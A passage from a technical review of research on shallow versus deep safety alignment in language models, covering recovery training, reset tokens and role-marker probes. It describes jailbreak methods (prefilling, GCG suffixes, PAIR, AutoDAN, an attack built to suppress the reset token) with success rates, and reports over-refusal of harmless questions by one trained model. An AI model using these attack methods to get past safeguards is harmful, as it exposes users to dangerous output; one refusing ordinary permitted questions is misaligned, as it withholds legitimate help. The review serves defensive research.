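| AutoDAN | 74.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| SelfCipher | 51.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| JailbreakChat | 41.0 | 35.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| PAIR | 76.0 | 78.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 |
| Code Attack | 86.0 | 88.0 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
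| Average | 70.6 | 47.3 | 14.6 | 8.8 |

CompletingAttack is the attack most similar to a prefill. It removes the chat formatting and rewords the request as the beginning of a text, which the model then continues. Recovery examples helped a great deal against it, and Qi and colleagues' recipe, which Yuan and colleagues ran as a baseline, also scored 25.0%. But recovery examples did not help against Code Attack or PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request until it looks harmless. The "Sorry" sum weakened all six attacks and accounts for most of the total improvement.

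Yuan and colleagues tested whether including harmful answers in the training data was enough by itself. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on the same pairs of safe and harmful answers but scores each answer as a whole. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate over the five attacks other than Code Attack was 57.3% with ordinary safety training, 51.2% with direct preference optimization, and 9.6% with DeRTa. Harmful text in the training data is therefore not enough, and the model also needs a training target at the positions where it should turn back.

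A late refusal is of little use if the model has already given the dangerous information. Yuan and colleagues therefore rescored their results under a stricter rule, counting any answer that contained a harmful step as a failure. In almost all cases, the model had refused before giving a harmful step.

Llama 3 70B's average helpfulness score on mathematics, knowledge and general instructions barely changed, from 81.9 to 81.4, but the DeRTa model refused many more harmless questions. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python program, it refused 64.0%, compared with 18.8% for the model with ordinary safety training. A likely cause is the number of "Sorry" targets, since each harmful answer supplies one for every token, including the first, and the training data included no suspicious-looking text that the model should continue.

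Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data cut the refusals to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. That is a good trade, although the test used the remaining questions from the same set, so the improvement on other borderline requests may be smaller. The refusal problem did not show up at all on general benchmarks. The recovery examples of Qi and colleagues may have caused a milder form of it, which their benchmarks would not have shown.

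### The same problem in imitation learning

Long before anyone aligned a language model, roboticists encountered this difficulty in imitation learning, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why copying good behaviour accurately is not enough.

If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert gets into, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow with T²ε rather than Tε. A mistake can put the learner in a situation the expert never reached. Its training doesn't cover that situation, so it is likely to err again and may keep making mistakes until the end. An error at step t can therefore spoil all of the remaining T − t steps, and summing these over t gives the T² growth. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, Tε is 0.1 and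 T²ε is 10. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner trains on correct previous outputs and then has to rely on its own. The formula for that problem gives about 4.7 expected mistakes with these numbers. Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model in the same way, with somebody else's correct tokens as the context.

A program trained to imitate an expert can fail in situations the expert never got into, as two video game experiments show. In the first, a program learned to steer a racing kart from a person's laps on a track without barriers. Training on more laps did not reduce its falls off the track, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. In the second, a program playing Super Mario Bros. often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the program had no example of what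 to do when standing right next to it. Similarly, a language model trained only on immediate refusals has no example of how to turn back when it is twenty tokens into a harmful answer.

Their solution, called DAgger (for dataset aggregation), runs in a loop:

1. Train the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
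4. Add these answers to the data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off the track.

The theory behind it also accounts for recovery. If ε now measures the learner's errors in the situations it reaches itself, the extra penalty is at most uTε, where u is the largest penalty that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert can get back on course within a few steps, u is small and the total grows only in proportion to T. Refusal should be a favourable case, because a model can refuse after any text, unless the answer has already given away the harmful information, which a later refusal can't take back.

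Safe reinforcement learning has a related idea, the recovery policy. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) gives a robot one policy that pursues the task and another that only steers back to safety. A safety critic estimates how likely the next action is to lead to a violation, and the recovery policy takes over when that estimate passes a threshold. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded violations, so the robot does not have to cause them all itself, and then keep learning from the robot's own experience. Across simulated tasks, this gave 2 to 20 times as much task success per violation as the next best method.

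Qi and colleagues mention recovery policies and safe control as related to their method, but leave the connection for future work. One difference is that their model has no separate critic, so the same network has to write the answer, detect that it has become harmful and change course. The effect fades at greater depths, which suggests that the network only partly learned to detect harmful answers.

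### Borrowed mistakes

Like DAgger, recovery examples put the model in bad situations and show it the right action there, but the model didn't get into those situations by itself. Qi and colleagues used harmful openings written by a jailbroken copy of Llama. Yuan and colleagues generated theirs with a Llama 3 8B model that they had fine-tuned to be malicious, then used GPT-3.5 to improve the grammar, vary the wording and remove any safety warnings. The Mistral models therefore learned to recover from the mistakes of a different model family. Neither method includes the step that gives DAgger its guarantee, which is finding where the model goes wrong after training and collecting new openings there.

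Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that, for reasoning models, a fixed set of harmful openings taken from other sources covers only a small part of the ways a model can go wrong, and that the model's own errors change during training. They therefore train the model on unsafe reasoning it has just produced. Other methods still use openings from other sources. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) uses them in reinforcement learning, and *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) follows it by adding them to half of its training data.

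Other writers produced the harmful openings used in training, and how much this matters depends on the attack. In a prefilling attack, someone other than the model writes the opening, so this training is reasonable preparation. In a suffix or sampling attack, the model writes the harmful opening itself. The results of Qi and colleagues on HEx-PHI fit this distinction. Attack success rates fell to between 2.8% and 4.5% for prefills, but only to 11.3% for sampling and 18.4% for suffixes. This is weak evidence, because a suffix may also obscure the request, and repeated sampling counts the worst of many answers.

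An attacker can search for the state from which a model is least able to recover, a difficulty that was absent when DAgger was tested on kart racing. Cutting the start of a harmful answer at random points samples bad states without searching for the worst one. Lyu and colleagues propose searching for it during training, including states in which harmful words interrupt a refusal already under way.

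## Why standard training leaves later tokens unchanged, and a penalty that would reach them

Recovery examples work because they supply text that ordinary safety training lacks. In March 2026 Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argued that ordinary training could not reach the same result even with more data or a longer run, and that standard objectives fail to produce deep alignment "regardless of optimization quality". Young offers a proof but no experiments, and the proof holds for a narrower case than Young claims.

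### Expected harm, one token at a time

Young considers training that gives every finished answer a harm score between 0 and 1 and minimises

λ · E[harm] + KL(P ‖ P₀)

P₀ is the base model and λ sets how much harm counts. The average E runs over answers that the model writes itself.

Let Hₜ be the expected harm of an answer after its first t tokens, if the model completes it in its usual way. H₀ is the average harm before the model has written anything, and after the last token H equals the answer's actual harm score. Each token changes the expected harm by Δₜ = Hₜ − Hₜ₋₁. A harmful opening raises the expected harm, and a refusal lowers it. The average change over the tokens the model might write next is zero, because Hₜ₋₁ already accounts for those tokens and their probabilities. A sequence with this property is a martingale.

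For example, a model writes three-token answers that start with "Sure" with probability 0.3 and "Sorry" with probability 0.7. Answers that start with "Sure" have a harm score of 1, and all others score 0. The expected harm before the first token, H₀, is therefore 0.3. Writing "Sure" raises the expected harm to 1, a change of +0.7, and writing "Sorry" lowers it to 0, a change of −0.3. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. The last two tokens don't change the expected harm because the first token already determines the score.

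Young calls the average of Δₜ² the harm information at position t. It measures how much the token there affects the harm score, and the values for all positions add up to the score's variance. In the example, the harm information at the first position is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, which is the entire variance.

Training adjusts the model's weights by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change would alter the loss fastest. Young shows that the gradient of expected harm is a sum with one term per position. The term for position t is the average, over the text that may precede it, of

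Cov( Hₜ , ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) )

The quantity after the comma is the change in the weights that would make the token yₜ more likely. The covariance is large if the tokens at this position differ in how much harm they lead to, and zero if the expected harm is the same whichever token comes next.

The derivation starts from a standard formula for models that learn from their own samples, in which the gradient is the average of harm × ∇ log P(y). Young splits the harm into its steps Δ and log P(y) into its tokens, which produces a product for every pair of positions. Products of two different positions average to zero. If the harm step comes later than the token, its mean is zero given the tokens before it. If it comes earlier, it is already fixed when the model draws the token, and the token's ∇ log P has mean zero. Only products with matching positions remain.

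Suppose that one adjustable number z controls the first token in the example, where z is the log-odds of "Sure", or log[p/(1 − p)] if "Sure" has probability p. Raising z changes the log-probability of "Sure" at a rate of 0.7 and that of "Sorry" at a rate of −0.3. The covariance is 0.3 × 1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0 × (−0.3) = 0.21, so training lowers z. After "Sure", suppose the model continues with "here" 90% of the time and "but" 10% of the time. Raising the log-odds of "here" changes the log-probabilities of "here" and "but" at rates of 0.1 and −0.9, and the expected harm is 1 with either word. The covariance is 0.9 × 1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 × (−0.9) = 0, so training doesn't make "but" more likely.

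### The harm horizon

The harm horizon is the smallest number k such that the first k tokens determine the harm score. In the example, k is 1. Positions beyond the horizon carry no information about harm, so they add nothing to the gradient of expected harm. The only other term in the objective is the KL penalty, which penalizes divergence from the base model, so the best a model can do beyond the horizon is match the base model. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the optimal solution to this objective rather than a failure of training.

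Few real harm scores would have such a sharp cutoff, and Young also proves a version that doesn't require one. At each position, the squared size of the gradient is at most the harm information times a constant that reflects how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights. If one position has a hundredth as much harm information as another, the limit on its gradient is a tenth as high. If each position has its own parameters and λ is small, the KL divergence at each position after training is at most on the order of λ² times the harm information.

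Young uses this to explain the falling KL curves that Qi and colleagues found. The formula matches those curves only loosely, because it averages over text the trained model writes, whereas Qi and colleagues measured the curves on harmful answers that another model had written.

### What a late refusal is worth

The argument depends on the harm score given to an answer that starts to comply and then refuses. In the example, "Sure, but no" scores 1, as bad as full compliance. Few judges would score it that way. Suppose instead that "but" always leads to a refusal with a score of 0. "Sure" then raises the expected harm only to 0.9, and the next token determines the outcome. The covariance after "Sure" is 0.09, and 30% of answers start with "Sure", so this position adds 0.027 to the gradient. That is no longer zero, but it is one seventh of the 0.189 that the first position adds.

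This is probably the usual case. Young notes that the softmax function, which turns a model's raw scores into probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero. A model could therefore break off a harmful answer at any point, even if it rarely does. If doing so lowers the harm score, the exact horizon extends as far as the answer can still improve, and only the softer bound applies.

The optimum can change too. Young's formula for the best model inside the horizon multiplies each token's base probability by e^(−λH), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With λ = 5, "but" keeps its weight of 0.1 after "Sure", while the weight of "here" falls from 0.9 to about 0.006. The best model would then choose "but" and turn back 94% of the time, so the objective would produce deep alignment without a term for recovery.

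Training may stop long before it gets there. If the model in this example follows the gradient of expected harm, the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.3 to 0.001, while the probability of "but" after "Sure" rises only from 0.10 to 0.22. By then expected harm is below 0.001, and almost no gradient remains for either token. The result is shallow because of the path training takes, even though the objective would have rewarded going further. This is the opposite of Young's interpretation, but it agrees with the simpler point that a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces a bad opening to learn from.

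The horizon therefore depends on both the text and the harm score. Young acknowledges that a reward model trained on limited preference data may have a horizon of its own. For example, if all its training pairs compare an immediate refusal with full compliance, it may never have learned to score a late refusal above no refusal.

### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's remedy is an extra term in the loss:

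μ · E_Q[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · (1 − P(recovery token | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)) ]

Q is a collection of harmful openings, so the text comes from outside the model. The recovery tokens are those in Young's definition of recoverability. μ sets the weight of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, makes it smaller at later positions. The harm horizon does not affect the penalty, which produces a gradient wherever a recovery token is possible but not certain after text from Q.

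Beyond the horizon, Young solves for the best model exactly. If the base model would write a recovery token with probability p₀, the new probability p satisfies

log-odds(p) = log-odds(p₀) + b, with b = μγᵗ⁻¹

and the KL divergence from the base model at that position is b · p − log(1 − p₀ + p₀eᵇ).

If p₀ = 0.01, the log-odds are −4.6. Adding b = 5 raises them to 0.4, a probability of about 0.60. The KL divergence is then 5 × 0.60 − log(0.99 + 1.48), or about 2.1 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural). The table applies the same model across an answer with μ = 5 and γ = 0.98, and assumes that p₀ stays at 0.01.

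| Token position | b | Recovery probability | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| 10 | 4.17 | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 25 | 3.08 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 1.86 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

Even with a discount of only 2% per token, the penalty has almost no effect by token 100. An attacker needs to supply about 55 harmful tokens to push the recovery probability below 5%. Doubling μ adds only about 34 tokens to that requirement, because the required length grows with the logarithm of μ in Young's formula.

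With no discount (γ = 1), the 60% would hold at every position, however long the prefill, provided that p₀ does not fall. It may well fall as the harmful text gets longer. If the base model's chance of a recovery token is one in a million, b has to be about 13.8 to give recovery a 50% chance. The total KL divergence also grows with every position the penalty covers, and Young infers that deeper alignment may make the model lose some fluency or knowledge.

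That drawback could be smaller than it looks. The KL term averages over the model's own answers, and an aligned model hardly ever writes the openings in Q. Young points out in an appendix that b should therefore be multiplied by the ratio of how often Q contains an opening to how often the model writes it. If Q contains an opening a hundred times as often as the model writes it, b at token 100 is 68 instead of 0.68, and recovery is practically certain. By the same logic, a large divergence on text that the model almost never writes should do little harm to ordinary answers.

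A more practical problem is that the penalty would act very slowly when the model is unlikely to recover. If p is the probability of recovery, the penalty's gradient with respect to the log-odds of recovery is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.01 and about one millionth when p is one in a million. Recovery examples use the loss −log p, whose gradient has magnitude 1 − p, close to its maximum in both cases. Young offers the penalty as a theoretical basis for recovery examples, and the two have the same aim, but they would behave quite differently in training. The penalty's closest tested relative is the "Sorry" term of Decoupled Refusal Training, which uses the logarithm, as recovery examples do.

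The penalty also rewards particular words whether or not a refusal follows. Young's examples of recovery tokens include "I", which could also begin "I will now explain step three". A model could write "Sorry for the long list" and continue with the harmful answer. A base model usually continues a refusal once one has started, but the prefix experiment that showed this put the refusal at the start of the answer, not after fifty tokens of instructions. Recovery examples avoid part of this problem because they train the model on the whole refusal. Young adds that stopping halfway may sometimes be worse than finishing the answer and putting it in context.

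### Late tokens the model already predicts well

Lyu and colleagues published a rival explanation in June 2026. Young argues that late tokens get no gradient because nothing depends on them any more, while Lyu and colleagues argue that late tokens get little because the base model already predicts them. The latter account covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), where the training text comes from a dataset.

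When training raises the probability of a token, the gradient on that token's raw score (its logit) is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose a base model gives the opening "Sorry" a probability of 0.01, and the thirtieth token of the same refusal a probability of 0.99 once it has seen the first twenty-nine. The gradient is then 0.99 for the opening and 0.01 for the thirtieth token, so training mostly changes the opening. A small change there is enough to start a refusal, which the base model already tends to continue because it predicts each token from the ones before it.

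Lyu and colleagues assume that, after some position, the base model gives every next token in the safety data a probability above 1 − ε. Each late token then contributes at most C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient, where C is an upper limit on how strongly the weights can affect the raw scores. With ε = 0.01, the contribution is at most about 0.14C.

The same assumption also deals with a difficulty in Young's proof. A language model uses the same weights at every position, so an update meant to change the first token's prediction could also change later ones. But softmax probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely change when the underlying scores change slightly, so confident late predictions stay nearly the same whichever position caused the update.

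The measured probabilities are much lower than the theorem requires. Lyu and colleagues ran the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B over the 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers from Qi and colleagues' training set. The average next-token probability rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They treat this as a softer form of consistency, since open-ended text can continue in many equivalent ways, and don't claim it literally satisfies the assumption. But at ε = 0.5 their limit is 2C, which is weaker than the limit of about 1.4C that holds for any token. At these probabilities the proof no longer shows that the gradient concentrates at the start. The pull of 1 − p on later tokens would average about half its maximum, and a long refusal has many of them.

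The theorem about whole training runs also requires a set number of steps and a learning rate small enough to keep predictions for late tokens within a chosen distance of the base model's, because each update slightly weakens the consistency. It therefore describes short runs with small updates better than long ones.

Models tend to continue a response consistently with how it began, which helps explain why the late predictions change so little. But in supervised fine-tuning, every late token follows the start of a refusal, so even large changes to those predictions might not train the model to stop partway through a harmful answer.

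### Stored harmful answers and shared weights

The claim that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment is harder to defend for DPO. Young lists DPO among the methods the analysis covers, but the theorem averages over answers sampled from the model, whereas DPO trains on harmful answers stored in a dataset. Every token of a rejected answer, including those far beyond any harm horizon, adds its own term to the gradient, so the zero-gradient result does not apply.

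Three other things limit what the model can learn from DPO at those positions. If the model predicts the harmful token with near certainty, the gradient is small, which is the case Lyu and colleagues analyse. The gradient for the whole pair also shrinks as the model comes to prefer the refusal, and a large change in the first token's probability can be enough to produce that preference. Making one harmful token less likely also does not make a refusal likely. Suppose the next harmful word has a probability of 0.9 and "Sorry" has 0.0001. If training halves the harmful word's probability and the other tokens share the difference in proportion, "Sorry" rises only to 0.00055. Most of the probability taken from the harmful word goes to other ways of continuing the harmful answer.

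In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, DPO made attacks only slightly less successful, which is consistent with this. So DPO produced shallow alignment there, though not for the reason Young proves.

Shared weights also weaken the claim, because the model's predictions at a position can change even if that position has no gradient of its own. Young concludes in an appendix that the KL divergence may therefore stay above zero beyond the horizon, but calls such late changes incidental and proves that they have no correlation with harm. The proof is less reassuring than it sounds, because the harm score is by definition already fixed beyond the horizon, and a fixed number has no correlation with anything. An incidental change could still make the model more likely to turn back from a harmful response.

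Young predicts that it does not, and that aligned models will differ from their base models at late positions without being more likely to write a recovery token there. Measuring both the difference and the probability of a recovery token after the same harmful openings would test this. The existing evidence is indirect. Bach and colleagues found a late divergence of 0.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, which fits the first half of the prediction. The results of Qi and colleagues count somewhat against the second half, since Llama 2's chat model gave harmful continuations after forty harmful tokens less often than its base model gave harmful answers without a harmful opening.

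Their recovery examples give clearer evidence that safety training at some token positions can change behaviour at others. Training on openings of at most five harmful tokens also helped the model recover after ten or twenty, though the effect had mostly faded by forty.

### Completing the training at later positions

In the AAAI 2026 version of *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that late positions are undertrained for two reasons. They say that later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes the gradient. They also say that early tokens influence every prediction that follows, so the weights behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss.

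This explanation is the least developed. These models are transformers, so every prediction passes through the same number of layers, and it is not obvious why a longer context should weaken the gradient. Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size by position, but their main evidence is KL curves and counts of base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does.

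They counted more base-favoured tokens in harmful contexts than in harmless ones, about 45 against 30 at the first positions and 35 against 25 later on. They take these tokens as a sign of incomplete learning. But probabilities always add up to 1, so whenever two models disagree, each must favour some tokens more than the other does. The count was also highest at the start of the answer, where alignment had changed the model most. (The comparison set a Llama 3.1 base model against a Llama 3 aligned model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.)

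The method they built on this idea nevertheless improves resistance to attack. It trains a copy of the aligned model, the student, with two losses. One makes the student imitate an artificial teacher, whose raw score for each token is

1.2 × (aligned model's score) − 0.2 × (base model's score)

The teacher's score extends the difference that alignment made by a fifth. If the aligned model scores "Sorry" at 3 and the base model scores it at 1, the teacher's score is 3.4. At each position of a harmful answer, the other loss penalises the square of the student's score for each of the 100 tokens that the base model favours most relative to the aligned model. The penalty gets slightly stronger where there are more base-favoured tokens. Penalising the square pulls a score towards zero, so it suppresses a token only if its score was positive.

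The harmful answers were responses to the 330 HEx-PHI requests, and the imitation data came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. No term in the objective rewards a refusal at any position. The model is given harmful text as context, as it is with recovery examples, but it learns only to move further from its base model.

The paper reports several attacks that are easy to confuse. The drop from 47.5% to 0.2% mentioned earlier belongs to the version that adjusts token scores while the model writes, against prefills of only four tokens. That version has to run the base model alongside the aligned one at every step, which is why Bach and colleagues wanted a trained replacement. The trained models faced a complete affirmative opening on AdvBench requests, with these attack success rates in percent:

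| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9 | 44.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1 | 16.4 |

The introduction claims a reduction of 96–98% across model families, but only Llama 2 reached that. The table and the preprint's abstract both give a range of 48–98%. Qwen 2.5 still complied in almost half of the cases.

Results for the suffix attack GCG cover only Llama 2, where its success rate fell from 51.0% to 0.4%. The starting rate had a standard deviation of 42.9 points across runs. On the same model, with Qi and colleagues' recovery examples, prefill attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time and GCG 1.6%, so the two methods performed almost equally well. They also gave the same protection against later harmless fine-tuning. The main results omit recovery examples on the three newer models, where a comparison would have been more informative.

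Scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.2 points, but none of these tests measures over-refusal. On Qwen 3, the share of attacked answers that reasoned explicitly about safety rose from 37.8% to 60.2%. Bach and colleagues see this as a sign that deeper alignment improves deliberation. Training on worked mathematics solutions may instead have encouraged the model to reason more.

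### Refusal as a state the model never leaves

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao and colleagues) examines how deep safety alignment should go. It represents the model as a Markov chain and training as a series of small, progressively shrinking additions to the chain's transition probabilities. The main theorem gives the number of steps and the learning rate that make a refusal state almost impossible to leave.

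Their simplest example has a refusing state and an ordinary state. At first, a model that is refusing goes on refusing with probability 0.7, and a model in the ordinary state starts refusing with probability 0.2. Every training step favours staying in the refusal. The first probability rises to 0.773 after one step and 0.839 after two, and the theorem guarantees that it comes within 0.01 of certainty after 65. (The simple sum passes 1 at the sixth step, so in their simulations Kao and colleagues rescale it.)

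The other probability stays at 0.2 throughout. If the ordinary state represents a harmful answer in progress, the training has not made the model more likely to stop. The refusals also last partly by assumption, and Lyu and colleagues' experiments, which inserted harmful text into refusals, contradict that assumption.

The answer about depth is also weaker than it appears. Kao and colleagues number the refusal states and define the best depth as the highest-numbered state that meets the theorem's conditions. In one example, state 1 requires a learning rate above 0.06 and state 2 requires one above 0.08, so a rate of 0.075 gives a depth of 1. These thresholds depend on the starting probabilities and the strength of the push, not on position in the text, so swapping the two labels would change the depth to 2.

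The practical proposal is to rotate the phrases of each training answer so that the refusal appears in each position in turn. On Gemma 2B, the average safety score was 0.35 without alignment, 0.42 with plain refusals, 0.46 with recovery examples and 0.61 with rotation. The training set had only 100 harmful instructions, and the judge was a model with one billion parameters. The version accepted at the NeurIPS conference, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models* (2025), reports improvements on six models. Kao and colleagues warn that rotation can also make ordinary states hard to leave, which could reduce usefulness. They advise using few examples and stopping training early.

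They also suggest that several shallow models could make up for the lack of a deep one. If five models may have a combined risk of 10%, each can have a risk of 2%. For a majority vote, their formula allows each of W models a risk of 1/2 − √(ln(1/ε)/(2W)), where ε is the acceptable risk for the group. With ε = 0.1, this is again about 2% for five models and 26% for twenty, but it is negative for three, so the formula gives no guarantee. In their experiment, though, three shallowly aligned models together scored higher than one model trained on recovery examples. The majority-vote formula requires the models to fail independently, but models with the same weakness in their training are likely to fail on the same prefill.

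## Stopping a harmful answer midway with a reset token or a repeated role marker

A model trained on recovery examples can break off a harmful answer, but the user still sees what it had already written. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) adds a reset token to the model's vocabulary so that this text can be removed. When the model writes the token, the software returns only the text that follows it. The earlier text stays in the model's context while it writes the new answer. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that it may be easier for a model to recognise harmful text once some of it exists than to prevent every harmful answer in advance.

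### Training a model to reset

Each training example has a request x, a safe answer s and an unsafe answer u. Zhang and colleagues cut u at random points until a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, classified the part before the cut as unsafe, so the reset token follows text that already shows some sign of harm. Qi and colleagues' cuts, by contrast, could fall after a single token, before anything harmful had appeared.

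The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which minimises

−log P(reset, s | x, start of u) − log P(s | x)

This is a recovery example with one extra token. On its own it did little. On harmful test requests, Llama 3 8B reset in only 0.2% of its answers and Gemma 2 2B in 2.4%. After a second stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), the rates were 49.9% and 60.6%. That stage used two kinds of pair:

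| Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|
| start of u, reset, s | u |
| s | start of s, reset, u |

Ordinary DPO can satisfy a preference for refusals by changing little more than the first token. The pair in the top row prevents this because both answers begin with the same unsafe text. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between their log-probabilities, so the terms for the shared opening cancel and the loss compares resetting with continuing from the same harmful start. DPO can therefore train recovery, provided the two answers share a harmful opening.

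The pair in the bottom row should discourage needless resets, but its rejected answer has two faults, the needless reset and the unsafe text after it. A model can satisfy the preference by making only the unsafe text less likely, which may be why the models reset so readily. In one printed answer, Llama declines to write a tutorial on fake news, resets, and declines again. Zhang and colleagues mention a version with safe text after the reset, which would leave the needless reset as the only fault, but they did not try it.

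### Safety, helpfulness and wasted text

The experiments trained base models on 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 general pairs, and the comparison models trained on the same data without resets. Llama gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful requests with resets and 5.2% without. Gemma's rates were 6.1% and 10.8%. The abstract gives 6.1% as Llama's starting rate and describes the new model as four times as safe, but in the results table 6.1% is Gemma's rate with resets, and Llama's improvement is about 3.5 times. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training data and scored the answers, so the scores would miss any unsafe answers it doesn't recognize. With resets, Llama's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of helpfulness, rose from 6.68 to 7.12, while Gemma's fell from 5.20 to 4.96.

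Most of the resets seem to have been unnecessary. Llama had been resetting on half of the harmful requests. When the researchers lowered the reset token's raw score by 20, which should make resets rare, the rate of unsafe answers doubled, but only to about 3%. On these requests, resets delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut useful output by 12%. On other evaluations, the models almost never reset. A chat service that displays text as the model writes it must also either hold the text back or show users text it may have to withdraw.

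Later methods are designed to discard less of the answer. *Backtracking for Safety* (Sel et al., 2025) lets the model return to an earlier safe point, which need not be the beginning. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation and then write a token that specifies how far to go back.

Resets were especially useful against repeated sampling. With ten random samples per request, the Llama model without resets gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests, while the model with resets did so for 16%. For Gemma, the figures were over 80% and 39%.

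### An attack on the reset itself

An attacker who knows about the reset token will try to keep the model from writing it. Zhang and colleagues built such an attack on GCG, the suffix search described earlier. It looks for a suffix a that minimises

−log P(t | x, a) + Σᵢ max(0, 5 + log P(reset | x, a, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁))

where t is a harmful target text. The first term makes the target likely. The sum penalises any position where the probability of a reset exceeds e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%. If the model writes the target, continues and then resets, everything before the reset becomes the new target and the search resumes, for up to an hour on a high-end graphics processor per request. The table gives attack success rates in percent. AutoDAN rewrites handmade jailbreak prompts, and the last column gives the share of Llama's answers that contained a reset.

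| Attack | Gemma, no resets | Gemma, resets | Llama, no resets | Llama, resets | Llama answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 50.4 | 11.6 | 85.0 | 2.6 | 98.9 |
| GCG | 77.0 | 32.0 | 62.5 | 16.5 | 69.0 |
| Attack on the reset | 82.0 | 27.5 | 73.0 | 21.0 | 36.5 |
| AutoDAN | 82.0 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 37.0 | 84.5 |

The special attack did about as well as plain GCG, which suggests that suppressing one token at every position of a long answer is hard. But AutoDAN, which does not target resets, did better than both, so the special attack's results understate the worst case.

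The AutoDAN figures for Llama also add up to more than 100%, so at least 21.5% of the answers must have contained a reset and still ended in harmful text. Zhang and colleagues describe answers after a reset as almost always safe, but this evidently doesn't hold under AutoDAN. They note that a provider could return a fixed refusal whenever the model resets. That would prevent harmful text after a reset, but it would also turn every needless reset into a refusal.

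On Llama, the supervised stage alone cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 85.6% to 25.2%, but that of GCG attacks only from 65.5% to 60.5%. Training on harmful openings from other writers again protected the model more against prefills than against suffixes.

All these tests assume that the attacker cannot write the reset token or change its probability. A company that hosts the model can enforce this, but anyone who runs the model themselves can ban the token.

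### Why the role marker carries a safety signal

*Any-Depth Alignment*, by researchers at ByteDance and three universities, appeared at ICLR in 2026. Its method leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses the role marker that every chat model already has, the tokens that end the user's turn and open the assistant's. In ordinary safety training every refusal comes directly after this marker, so the model learns to decide there whether to refuse.

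Two earlier papers support this. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed the marker after harmful requests. Refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% for Llama 2 7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama 3 8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen 2 7B. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) copied activations (the numbers a network computes at each token) from harmless requests into harmful ones. Copying them at the marker made compliance much more likely than copying them at the request.

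Zhao and colleagues also compared activations at the last token of the request and at the end of the marker. For harmful requests that the model answered, activations at the first position resembled those for harmful requests it refused, while activations at the second resembled those for harmless requests it answered. The network thus separates harmful from harmless requests at the first position and answers from refusals at the second, so it can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

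To check that harm and refusal are different signals, Zhao and colleagues took harmless requests and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model tended to answer yes when they pushed its activations in the direction associated with harm. Pushing them in the direction associated with refusal still produced "No", a word that can express refusal but here meant that the request was harmless.

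### The probe experiments

The ByteDance team asked whether the marker would bring out the same signal in the middle of an answer. They took about 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations, cut the answers to 500 tokens, and stopped every 25 tokens. At each stop they inserted the role marker and recorded the activations at the marker and at the last token of the answer itself. They then trained linear probes on these activations. A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

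Probes at the inserted marker distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy on held-out conversations in every model family tested. Probes at the last written token were consistently less accurate. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful and harmless cases overlapped right after the request and separated further at the marker as the answer grew. Inserting only a line break worked less well than inserting part of the marker, and the word naming the assistant's role often worked best.

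Probe accuracy may partly reflect writing style. According to an appendix to *Any-Depth Alignment*, the harmful training answers came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless ones came from two public collections. A probe could therefore have learned to recognise that model's style. The harmful prefills in the tests of depth also came from a jailbroken GPT model, so those tests cannot rule this out. Tests in which the attacked models generated the harmful answers themselves are better evidence.

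### Two versions of the method

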